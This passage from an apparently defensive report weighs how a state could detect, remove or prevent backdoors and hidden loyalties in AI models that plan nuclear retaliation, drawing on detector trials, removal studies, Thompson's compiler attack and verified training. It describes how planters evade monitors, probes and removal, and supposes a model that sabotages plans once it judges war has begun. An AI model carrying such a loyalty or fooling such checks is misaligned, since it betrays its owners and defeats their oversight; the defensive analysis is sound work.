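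An owner could plant a separate decoy for each kind of sabotage it can imagine, such as omitting missiles, choosing the wrong targets or delaying the plan. Iwahana and colleagues suggest using several decoys but warn that this requires more computation and may make the model less useful.

Methods that seem to avoid such guesses have requirements of their own. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report a trigger success rate of about 1% after removal, with no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Their procedure first checks for a backdoor by comparing the model with a clean baseline model, and changes nothing if the model passes. An owner who had a suitable clean model would probably use it instead. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) disable 0.1% of a network's units and cut trigger success by more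 than 95% across six models. They find those units by searching for words that unlock harmful answers, so they still start with a guess about the planter's aim. The location of the backdoor also matters. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), two removal methods failed to reliably eliminate a backdoor hidden in the layer that turns words into numbers.

### Planters who know the removal method

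Most of these tests used backdoors whose makers had not prepared for the defence, but a few studies tested planters who had. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that locates a backdoor using an internal signature the defender prepared in advance. The planter knew the method but not the signature, and strengthened the backdoor to withstand it. The defence still cut the trigger's success rate to about 9% on one text-classification task and 11% on another. When the planter strengthened the backdoor further, accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped to 48%, and beyond that the model wrote nonsense. In models that read images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found a similar trade-off between evading removal and keeping the backdoor effective.

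These results favour the owner, but they come from the inventors of the defences, who also designed the attacks. Zhan and colleagues' prepared backdoors had no such trade-off in the 7-billion-parameter model, though they only had to survive ordinary retraining. Iwahana and colleagues did not test a planter who anticipates decoys, but they suggest that such a planter might build a backdoor that changes the network's internal numbers in an unusual way. More simply, the planter could insert several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues found that when a model had two to four backdoors, planting a decoy erased only about 36% of them, although training the decoy away removed most of the rest.

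An owner should therefore keep its removal data and decoys as secret as its test scenarios, and choose them after it receives the model. The planter then has to prepare for every method the owner might use.

### What a removal experiment can certify

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. An owner that does not know whether its model ever had a trigger cannot make that check. The model behaves well before and after the treatment, whether the treatment removed a backdoor, missed one or had nothing to remove. The strength of the certificate therefore depends entirely on how well the same treatment worked on other backdoors.

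Let p be the probability that the model has a working trigger before treatment, q the probability that the treatment disables such a trigger, and s the probability that the treatment introduces a new one, for instance through poisoned retraining data. If these risks are small, the residual doubt afterwards is about

p(1 − q) + s.

Suppose there is a chance p that the model contains a trigger, a chance q that retraining would remove it, and a chance s that the new data contain another. Retraining lowers the risk only if s is smaller than pq. If p is 5% and q is 50%, the break-even value of s is 2.5%, so carelessly chosen data could raise the risk.

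The owner can estimate q by having one team plant backdoors in copies of the deterrent model and a second team retrain the copies without knowing the triggers. If retraining removes the backdoor in all 60 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on q, its failure rate. If p is still 5% and the retraining data is clean, the residual doubt is then at most 0.25%. As with trials of detectors, the bound covers only backdoors like those the first team planted.

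The teams also have to define success carefully. Iwahana and colleagues tested each trigger on only 99 prompts, so a trigger that never worked in testing could still have a 3% success rate. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that after a defence neutralises the original trigger, quite different patterns can often activate the same backdoor. Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger inside a treated model that behaved normally, which leaves open whether later training could revive the backdoor. The trials should therefore include altered triggers and a round of ordinary updates after the treatment. The owner should repeat the trials whenever it changes the model. It should also archive the original weights, since retraining may erase evidence of who planted the backdoor.

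An honest certificate would state that retraining disabled, say, 60 of 60 backdoors that a named team had planted in copies of this model, and would list the kinds of backdoor the team tried. Like the search claim, this describes a procedure and its record on known cases. It cannot establish that this model has no trigger.

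## How well do existing detectors find planted triggers?

An owner with a reliable detector would not have to treat every model as though it contained a backdoor. The largest public trial of detectors is TrojAI, the IARPA programme that IFP considers well aimed but too small, which began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme assumes an outside supplier has built the model and the buyer can inspect only the finished product. A state that buys a deterrent AI is in the same position.

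### Blind tests on 19,264 models

The test team, which included the US standards agency NIST, trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in roughly half of them. The models ranged from small cybersecurity networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams developed their detectors on models they knew to be clean or backdoored, then sent the software to NIST. NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no network connection, so no one could study a suspect model by hand and adjust the answer.

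The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The teams settled on two approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. In a simple version, researchers collect many clean and backdoored models of the same design, pick the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups, and fit a formula that turns those weights into a suspicion score. Checking another model then takes very little computation.

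Trigger inversion starts with an output that a planter might want and searches for a small change that produces it when added to many different inputs. For example, no small patch should make a clean image classifier label every picture as a bird. If the search finds such a patch, the model probably has a backdoor, and the patch gives the owner some evidence of what the trigger looks like.

The table compares the score for the simple version of weight analysis with the best trigger-inversion score that Reese and colleagues list for the same group of models.

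| Task | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in pictures, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects in pictures, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Playing a simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Playing a randomised version, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did no better than guessing on the 2023 object-finding models, although it had done very well on the same task six months earlier. Reese and colleagues conclude that it works best on small models and becomes less effective on large, complex ones. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it needs far more computation and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can also perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same output.

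Both methods would be hard to use on a retaliation planner. The formulas in the table came from 121 to 288 example models per task, and few owners could afford to build that many copies of a large planner. Trigger inversion, like removal with decoy backdoors, requires guessing what the planter was trying to achieve.

### Perfect scores on language models

Only 194 of the TrojAI models, about 1%, were in the groups for large language models. In the April 2024 round, four teams reached an AUC of 1.00, but the test set had only 12 models. Each trigger was a fixed phrase, and each planted response was fixed text. One of the winning tools, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the planted response. In a wider trial on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98, while older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

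The report's summary nevertheless calls large language models an unsolved security problem, and says that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection obsolete. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because they came from fixed phrases. In the planning example, the trigger is a combination of events and the sabotaged plan would differ in every attack, so BAIT would have no fixed text to reconstruct.

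### Clean models that look sabotaged

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. In nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models, even with their best detectors. In the other three rounds, the figure was 1% to 3%.

Some of these models may have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data. If most pictures of cows show grass, for example, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovered the shortcut could exploit it much like a planted trigger. In one round, 36 of 252 clean models were each misjudged by at least half the teams, and half of those models had trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. In some rounds, the misjudged models had also gone through heavier adversarial training, which developers use to make models harder to fool. Reese and colleagues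 have not confirmed that the misjudged models contained exploitable shortcuts, and the detectors may instead have performed poorly on unfamiliar data.

The owner of a deterrent AI should take a natural trojan, which nobody planted, as seriously as a planted one, because the missiles are missing from the plan either way. The owner should fix a natural trojan with better training data but respond to a planted one by looking for whoever planted it, and can't tell from a detector's alarm which kind is present.

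### Detectors that learn the test

A detector can also learn the peculiarities of its practice models instead of general signs of a backdoor. The test team checked for this overfitting by running detectors on models from other rounds. Several detectors that did well on one set of image classifiers did badly on the next. One group of teams, however, produced software that transferred better as the programme went on. Some early entries in the last of these image rounds scored very well on the practice models and poorly on the hidden ones.

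Changing a model's design or source data often had little effect on how well detectors worked, but details such as the number of passes through the training data had a very large effect. An owner therefore cannot assume that a published detection rate applies to its own deterrent AI. It would have to measure the rate again on copies of that model trained in the same way.

Detectors did better when combined. The test team merged the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams and scored the result with a measure that penalizes confident wrong answers. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.69. The combination scored 0.148, about 0.08 better than the best single team's detectors. Five of the detectors, chosen to differ from one another, did almost as well as all 17. A state that wants better detection would probably gain more from hiring a second independent team than from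 asking the first for another version of its detector.

### Triggers that work less often

Backdoored models could enter the April 2024 language-model round only if their triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The test team later took 12 rejected models whose triggers all fell below that level and tested them with the four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00. The detectors' new scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly what random guessing would get.

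This result comes from only 12 models, so it suggests a weakness but does not reliably measure its size. A similar test on question-answering models was much more reassuring. Most of their triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4, well below the original round's minimum of 0.75, yet half of the detectors lost less than 0.05 of AUC. Detectors can therefore find some weak triggers, but a perfect score on strong triggers does not guarantee that a detector will find weak ones.

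An attacker might well accept a weaker trigger that is more likely to pass inspection, because an AI planner that recalculates often during an attack would give the trigger several chances to work.

None of the TrojAI rounds fully tested the detectors against a planter who studies them and designs a backdoor to evade them. The test team made the rounds harder over time, but Reese and colleagues leave such adaptive triggers to future research, along with the cryptographic backdoors that no feasible inspection can find.

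### Finding a backdoor is not removing it

Reese and colleagues also conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. TrojAI scored removal treatments by multiplying the fraction of the trigger's success rate that the treatment eliminated by the fraction of ordinary accuracy that the model kept. A treatment that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% with no loss of accuracy scores 0.95 out of 1, but the trigger still has a one in twenty chance of working each time it appears.

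Knowing which parts of a model respond to a trigger may not be enough to stop the planted behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which known phrases switch the output from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal numbers into separate features. In a model with 8 billion parameters, one feature recognised the German trigger with an accuracy score of 0.946 out of 1, but disabling the features they had linked to the trigger reduced the switch to German by at most 2 percentage points. For French, the largest reduction was 79 points. The parts that recognise a trigger are evidently not always the parts that carry out the planted behaviour. Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers in advance, and nobody had designed the triggers to evade this analysis.

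### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Newer tools try to find hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger or the planter's aim. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes before it answers. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the public model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the largest differences.

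In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, which would have given a strong clue to an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor.

Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger produced differences that were 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. But a trigger such as a random string has no related topics, so an auditor who doesn't know the string may get no clue to it. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also needs a clean model similar enough to imitate the suspect, which the owner of a specialised military planner might not have.

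This tool has been tested against an adaptive planter, but only on the Harry Potter backdoor. The planter trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In the most evasive version, the telltale group fell to 86th place, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that a planter cannot evade the method without sacrificing the backdoor.

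A milder version of the same training produced a compromise that might suit a planter. The trigger worked 48% of the time and the telltale group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top 5% of the list, or 26 groups, would have narrowly missed it. But the backdoor also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have activated it, so ordinary testing might have exposed it.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, introduced by Bullwinkel and colleagues in 2026, is better suited to fixed strings. As Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, the scanner gets a model to leak poisoned training examples it has memorised, then reconstructs working triggers from them. It also looks for characteristic patterns in the model's output and in how the model connects one word to another. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but the model must have memorised the poisoned examples.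 When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, even though they had not designed the backdoor to evade the scanner. Someone trying to evade it could edit the weights directly, leaving no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Some detectors monitor a model while it runs instead of inspecting it beforehand. For example, a linear probe averages a model's activations on triggered inputs and on ordinary ones, and measures which average a new input's activations are closer to. In TrojAI's tests on language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. Probes averaged 0.998 when the planted text came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later.

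Building those probes required examples of the trigger, which an owner doesn't have. Anthropic built probes without such examples for its sleeper agents, the models whose backdoors survived safety training. It used pairs of generic prompts to find the difference between normal behaviour and defection.

A planter can try to evade activation-based detectors by training the model to produce similar activations with and without the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested four such detectors on a model trained this way, along with a new method that does not examine activations. It did not test Anthropic's probes, which also rely on activations. The table shows the AUCs for telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

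| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, 2 billion parameters | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed marker, 8 billion parameters | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| User appears to be a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Planter disguised the activations | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

The new method, functional attribution, makes many copies of the model with slightly different weights and records how the error on each input varies across the copies. Ordinary inputs depend on much the same parts of the network as a set of trusted examples, so their errors tend to rise and fall with the errors on those examples. A triggered input depends on other parts, so its error follows a different pattern.

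The disguised model was an adaptive attack on the activation-based detectors, and it weakened all four. It didn't test functional attribution in the same way, because the planter had done nothing to make the model's errors on triggered inputs vary with its other errors. Keenan and colleagues have shown that their method survives a disguise aimed at other detectors. This is a useful result, but a weaker one than the perfect score might suggest.

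The trusted examples are a further problem for a deterrent AI, because harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind also stood apart from ordinary ones in Keenan and colleagues' experiments. The first hours of a nuclear war would look unlike anything in an owner's peacetime records, so the detector might flag every input when commanders had the least time to investigate. The method also needs more computation than activation-based detectors, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less.

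### AI agents as inspectors

In November, Microsoft announced in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) that frontier AI agents, the most capable models working with software tools, can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), who report the experiments in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors by changing fewer than ten of a model's units.

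Two agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received one model at a time and had up to two hours to inspect it. They could examine the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy and no hint about where to look. Altogether they inspected 114 edited models and 103 clean ones.

| Agent | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
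| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra never declared a model clean, but the absence of a verdict from it was better evidence that a model was clean than a "clean" verdict from Claude. A backdoored model was 0.27 times as likely as a clean one to leave GPT-6 Astra without a verdict, and 0.44 times as likely to get a "clean" verdict from Claude. By the formula for a pass, an owner who began with a 1% suspicion of a backdoor should lower it to about 0.28% after no verdict from GPT-6 Astra, or about 0.44% after a "clean" verdict from Claude.

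Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic classifier from what the agents looked for and features of their own planting method. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (10%). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

None of these tests included a planter who adapted to evade detection. All the edited models were variations on three originals, and the classifier was trained on the same family of edits it was later tested on. The results support Microsoft's claim for this particular method of planting. A planter who knew which features the classifier measures could try to keep them within the normal range, and nobody has yet reported how well the backdoor would still work.

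### Hidden loyalties

Most of these experiments used a trigger that someone could write down. An attacker might instead give a model a hidden loyalty, a lasting tendency to serve someone other than its owner, and let the model judge when to act on it. A planning model loyal to a rival might work faithfully through every exercise and ordinary crisis, then weaken its plans once it concluded that a war with that rival had really begun. Its trigger would be that conclusion, drawn from thousands of details, none of which would need to be present in every war.

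Trigger inversion would have no small, consistent pattern to reconstruct, and a scanner for memorised strings might have no string to find. Reese and colleagues include related problems in their 2026 research agenda, such as backdoors that target a model's reasoning and "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to defect.

Some early experiments tested backdoors that come fairly close to hidden loyalties. Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer backdoor required the model to infer the user's profession from a short biography. The four activation-based detectors did poorly on it, but functional attribution scored 0.98. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to slant its advice towards redistribution, but only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Triggered prompts stood out by 7 standard deviations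 and near misses by 3.7, the narrowest gap among their eight backdoored models.

The study also examined two Chinese models for differences on politically sensitive topics, without planting a backdoor in either. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect and chance gives about 0.16, detection scored 0.30 or 0.54 for one model, depending on the measure of difference, and about 0.22 for the other. A broad political leaning was much harder to detect than an obsession with Harry Potter. The comparison could not establish whether anyone had intended the differences.

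In these experiments the planter still chose the condition, and the model only had to recognise it. A true loyalty would also have to work in situations the planter never foresaw. This would make it harder for an owner to search for, but also less dependable for the planter, like any trigger based on a general impression of war. A broad tendency may also show in many related situations, which would give the owner more differences to find when comparing the model with a clean one. But if the tendency also affects ordinary behaviour, the clean model will learn to imitate it and the difference will disappear.

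The danger depends heavily on the kind of model. A small classifier that sorts radar returns into "missile" and "no missile" has little capacity to infer whose war it is being used in, but a general language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts plans has the information and the ability to do so.

### What a pass and a flag are worth

An owner needs to turn a detector's record into a probability about its own model. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of models like the owner's contain a backdoor. A detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, which is somewhat better than Zeng and colleagues' classifier. Out of 10,000 such models, the results would be:

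| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 9,410 models that pass, 5 have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%. The detector flags the other 590, of which 95 have a backdoor, so a flag raises the chance to only about 16%. Most flagged models are clean because clean models are so much more common.

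An owner who can easily replace a flagged model should probably reject it, since even a 16% chance of sabotage is intolerable in a deterrent. If the model took years to build, the owner might try a second detector. If the two detectors make independent errors, a second flag raises the probability of sabotage to about 78%. TrojAI's natural trojans make independence doubtful, because many teams' detectors wrongly flagged the same clean models. Two flags may mean only that both detectors reacted to the same harmless oddity.

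If each new detector has a 95% chance of catching any backdoor, including one that earlier detectors missed, passing a second detector would reduce the chance that a model is backdoored to about 0.003%. A few more passes would make it negligible. Suppose instead that a fifth of planters can make a backdoored model look exactly like a clean one to every detector. Out of 10,000 models, 20 would then be backdoored models that no detector can tell from clean ones, and 80 would have backdoors that the detectors usually catch.

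After one pass, the doubt is about 0.24%. After two it is 0.204%, and further passes bring it ever closer to 0.202% but never below. They eliminate the 80 detectable backdoors and leave the ratio of the other 20 to the 9,900 clean models unchanged. In general, if p is the probability of a backdoor before any checks and e is the share of backdoors that evade every detector, residual doubt cannot fall below

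pe / (1 − p + pe).

When p is small, this floor is roughly p times e. If p is 1%, the floor would be about 0.5% if half of planters could evade every detector, and it would stay at 1% if all of them could.

More detectors also mean more false alarms. If ten detectors each independently flag 5% of clean models, an owner that requires a model to pass all ten will reject about 40% of clean models and still be unable to get below the floor.

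The owner cannot measure e by testing detectors on backdoors planted by its own testers, because the planters most likely to target a deterrent, foreign intelligence services, can download published detectors and revise a backdoored model until it passes them. They can also study the practice models that TrojAI released to encourage research. The owner could make this harder by keeping some detectors secret, as it does the test scenarios and decoys, but it would lose the outside criticism that would expose those detectors' faults. Once its detectors have caught all the backdoors they can, the owner can reduce its remaining doubt only by improving the detectors or by making it less likely that anyone planted a backdoor.

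## Can control over how the model was built replace inspection?

An owner could try to certify how a model was built instead of inspecting the result. If the owner knows which data and code went in, supervises the training and seals the weights afterwards, any backdoor must have come from the data or code. This kind of certification relies on people and records, and could establish that the model has no backdoor without proving that it behaves correctly on every input. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem in ordinary software since the 1980s and found a clean solution for compilers.

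### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a sabotaged compiler can plant a backdoor that does not appear in any source code. His target was the Unix login program.

1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates the login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password as well as the user's own.
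2. He adds a second rule. When the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules. This relies on a known trick for writing a program that reproduces its own text.
3. He translates this source with the normal compiler and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both rules from the source, which is now clean.
5. Whenever someone builds a new compiler from the clean source, the installed binary puts both rules back. The new compiler is sabotaged too, and so is every login program it translates.

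A reviewer could read every line of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could hide the sabotage in other programs that process code, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to detect.

### Checking one compiler with another

Security specialists long assumed that nothing could counter this attack. In the 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler proved that a second compiler can expose it. In the simplest case, compiling the source code S with the suspect compiler A is supposed to reproduce A. The tester also has an unrelated compiler, T.

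1. Translate S with T. The result, B, is a working compiler that follows S, but its binary differs from A's because T translates in its own way.
2. Translate S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, A and B implement the same source code, so they translate S identically and C matches A. If A contains Thompson's rules, C lacks them and the two files differ.

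T can contain sabotage, as long as the sabotage doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers, and the tester can choose T after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. A match shows that the source code describes A accurately, so reviewers can read the source instead of the binary, but Wheeler stresses that it does not show that A is harmless.

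### Why training has no equally clean check

For a neural network, the training data, training code and random numbers correspond to source code, and the weights to the binary. An owner could repeat the training and compare the two sets of weights, but they often differ even without tampering because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies spread through the weights.

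In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle by making every chip do its additions in the same order. Training a model with about a billion parameters then took around 60% longer on one type of graphics processor. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but the owner needs two slower training runs instead of one at normal speed.

More fundamentally, a programming language defines what source code means, so two compilers can translate a program differently and still produce the same behavior. But nothing comparable defines what a network should learn from its data. If a second team trains with a different recipe, it gets a model that behaves differently, and neither model is the correct one. The owner can only repeat the same recipe with other machines and staff, which reveals departures from the recipe but not flaws in it.

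Wheeler's test is also valuable because a programmer can then read the source and work out what the compiler does. But reading a training set, even where practical, does not reveal everything a network will learn from it.

### Two builders and a referee

Arun and colleagues designed a procedure for a client that doesn't trust the computing centres training its model. The client fixes the starting weights, the data and the settings, and two centres train the model separately. Each centre saves its weights at intervals and computes a short digital fingerprint of each copy. If the final fingerprints match, the client accepts the model.

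If the centres' fingerprints differ, the client looks for the first interval in which they diverge. The centres rerun that interval, saving their weights more often, and the client keeps narrowing the search to a single training step and then to a single operation within that step. The client performs that operation itself to see which centre got it wrong. With 20 saved copies per round, the centres repeat less than 6% of the training. The client is guaranteed the right result if at least one centre is honest.

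A state could run both centres itself, with separate staff. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a planter who alters the run, the chance that both do is 0.25%, and the two planters would also have to make identical changes. But the centres may not be independent. The software that Arun and colleagues describe ran on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips, so both centres would rely on Nvidia's products. Wheeler notes that comparing chips is fundamentally harder than comparing software, and cites a 2016 demonstration of processor sabotage that a single chip-factory employee could carry out. A second centre also gives foreign spies a second place to steal the weights.

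### Proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could let a single supplier show the owner how it trained a model, without a second training run. The supplier first commits to its data and weights by publishing fingerprints that it cannot later match to anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a valid proof of training as one that shows the supplier has a dataset and a model matching those commitments, and that the stated algorithm produces that model from that dataset. The proof reveals neither the data nor the weights. *ZKBoost* provides such proofs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

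Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for neural networks. The supplier rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers and proves that all the intermediate values satisfy them. Much of the calculation consists of very long sums. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a million terms take about 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a supplier that has cheated will almost certainly fail at least one.

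Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far longer than the calculation itself. Training is harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves randomness (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving the full process requires too much computation to be practical for the architecture used by most language models. Researchers have therefore either kept to small models or proved something narrower. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, covers only further training of an existing model.

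| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriDP | That a step followed stated privacy rules | Up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.3–8.5 seconds per training example |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
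| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The same kind of step, tied to declared data | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on an auditor's texts | Up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations on one text, at the largest size |

A state could prove some training runs this way. At 15 minutes a step, proving 10,000 training steps of a small image classifier would take 104 days on the same equipment. Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps at VeriLoRA's slowest rate would take 29 days on one graphics processor. Proving the original training of a large planning model is impractical. VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the steps they cover, so at that rate, proving a run that occupied 10,000 processors would require ten million for the same period. The actual number would probably be higher, because ordinary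 training changes every weight and not just an add-on.

The owner of a retaliation planner could therefore realistically get a proof only of its fine-tuning. That proof would not cover the origins of the base model, and backdoors in a base model can survive fine-tuning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned model files as a threat alongside poisoned datasets.

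Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by leaving training out of the proof. The supplier commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the supplier cannot tune the model to them. Nobody can fake the resulting test score, but like any test result, it is weak evidence against a hidden trigger.

Even a complete proof of training would establish only that a particular program, dataset and set of random numbers produced the weights. The proof would still be valid if the data contained a backdoor. It also applies to a version of the model whose numbers have been converted to integers, so the owner would have to field that exact version.

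### Who chooses the random numbers

Repeating the training run, or proving that it was carried out as claimed, would not expose a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, like the one in the random Fourier network. A second centre that started from the same tampered numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies.

- The owner supplies the random numbers itself. This is the simplest solution, but it depends on whoever runs the owner's generator.
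- The supplier proves that it drew the numbers correctly. It could show, for instance, that it expanded a short starting number with a published formula, though someone still has to choose the starting number fairly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together by a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one of them is honest.

In a simple version of the protocol, each server picks a random string of 0s and 1s and publishes a commitment to it. After every server has committed, they reveal their strings, and the owner combines them by writing 0 at each position where the number of 1s is even and 1 where it is odd. One honest random string is enough to make the combined string random, because nobody else could see it before committing. A dishonest server might refuse to reveal its string to change the outcome, so the owner should treat a refusal as possible sabotage. A state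 could assign the servers to agencies that don't answer to one another.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit to all verified training. It works when the supplier provides only computing power and the owner has fixed everything else. If the supplier also designs the network and chooses how to train it, the owner has no independent recipe to check the training run against. The researchers leave that case to future work, but it is the usual one when a ministry hires an AI company.

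### Data too large to read

An owner can know which data went into a model without knowing whether the data are harmless. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2.5 million working years to read that much text, so the owner has to rely on automatic filters.

Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker can compensate by planting a thousand times as much. That would be about 287 million tokens, still only 0.0003% of the training data. A filter strict enough to stop this would probably also discard a lot of good data.

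Even a careful reader would miss some poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. They also describe inductive backdoors, which a model acquires by generalising from training data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour.

Records of the training data still help. An owner can keep the data in storage that no one can overwrite, require several people to approve each change, and log where every item came from. If a backdoor is found later, investigators can use the records to trace it and find other models trained on the same source. The risk of being traced may also deter people from planting one. The records are most useful for a sensor classifier trained on the owner's own radar recordings, because the dataset may be small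 enough for people to check and few outsiders could have tampered with it.

### Insiders and sealed weights

Once training is over, the owner can compare the fingerprint of the model in service with that of the approved file. During training, there is no fixed file to compare with because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording each step's weights, data and random numbers, but warn that storage would be a major bottleneck. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bytes each, the weights alone would fill 3.2 million gigabytes over 100,000 steps. Exactly repeatable training mostly solves this, because the owner can keep occasional copies and regenerate any step in between.

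AI companies may be far from this standard. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, lists three protections: auditing the finished model, preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. Its author suspects that the leading companies reliably have only the audits.

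All of these controls depend on the people who run them. An insider can approve bad data, weaken a filter or edit the training code before anyone fingerprints it. Requiring two or more people to approve a change makes this harder for a junior engineer, but Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for planting secret loyalties. The people who run a deterrent AI project should therefore not have the authority to waive its rules.

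If each team knows only its own part of the filtering, a single spy cannot learn how to get poisoned data past the whole system. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that this secrecy can lower the quality of the filters and give unusual power to the few people who understand all the parts.

### When AI builds and audits AI

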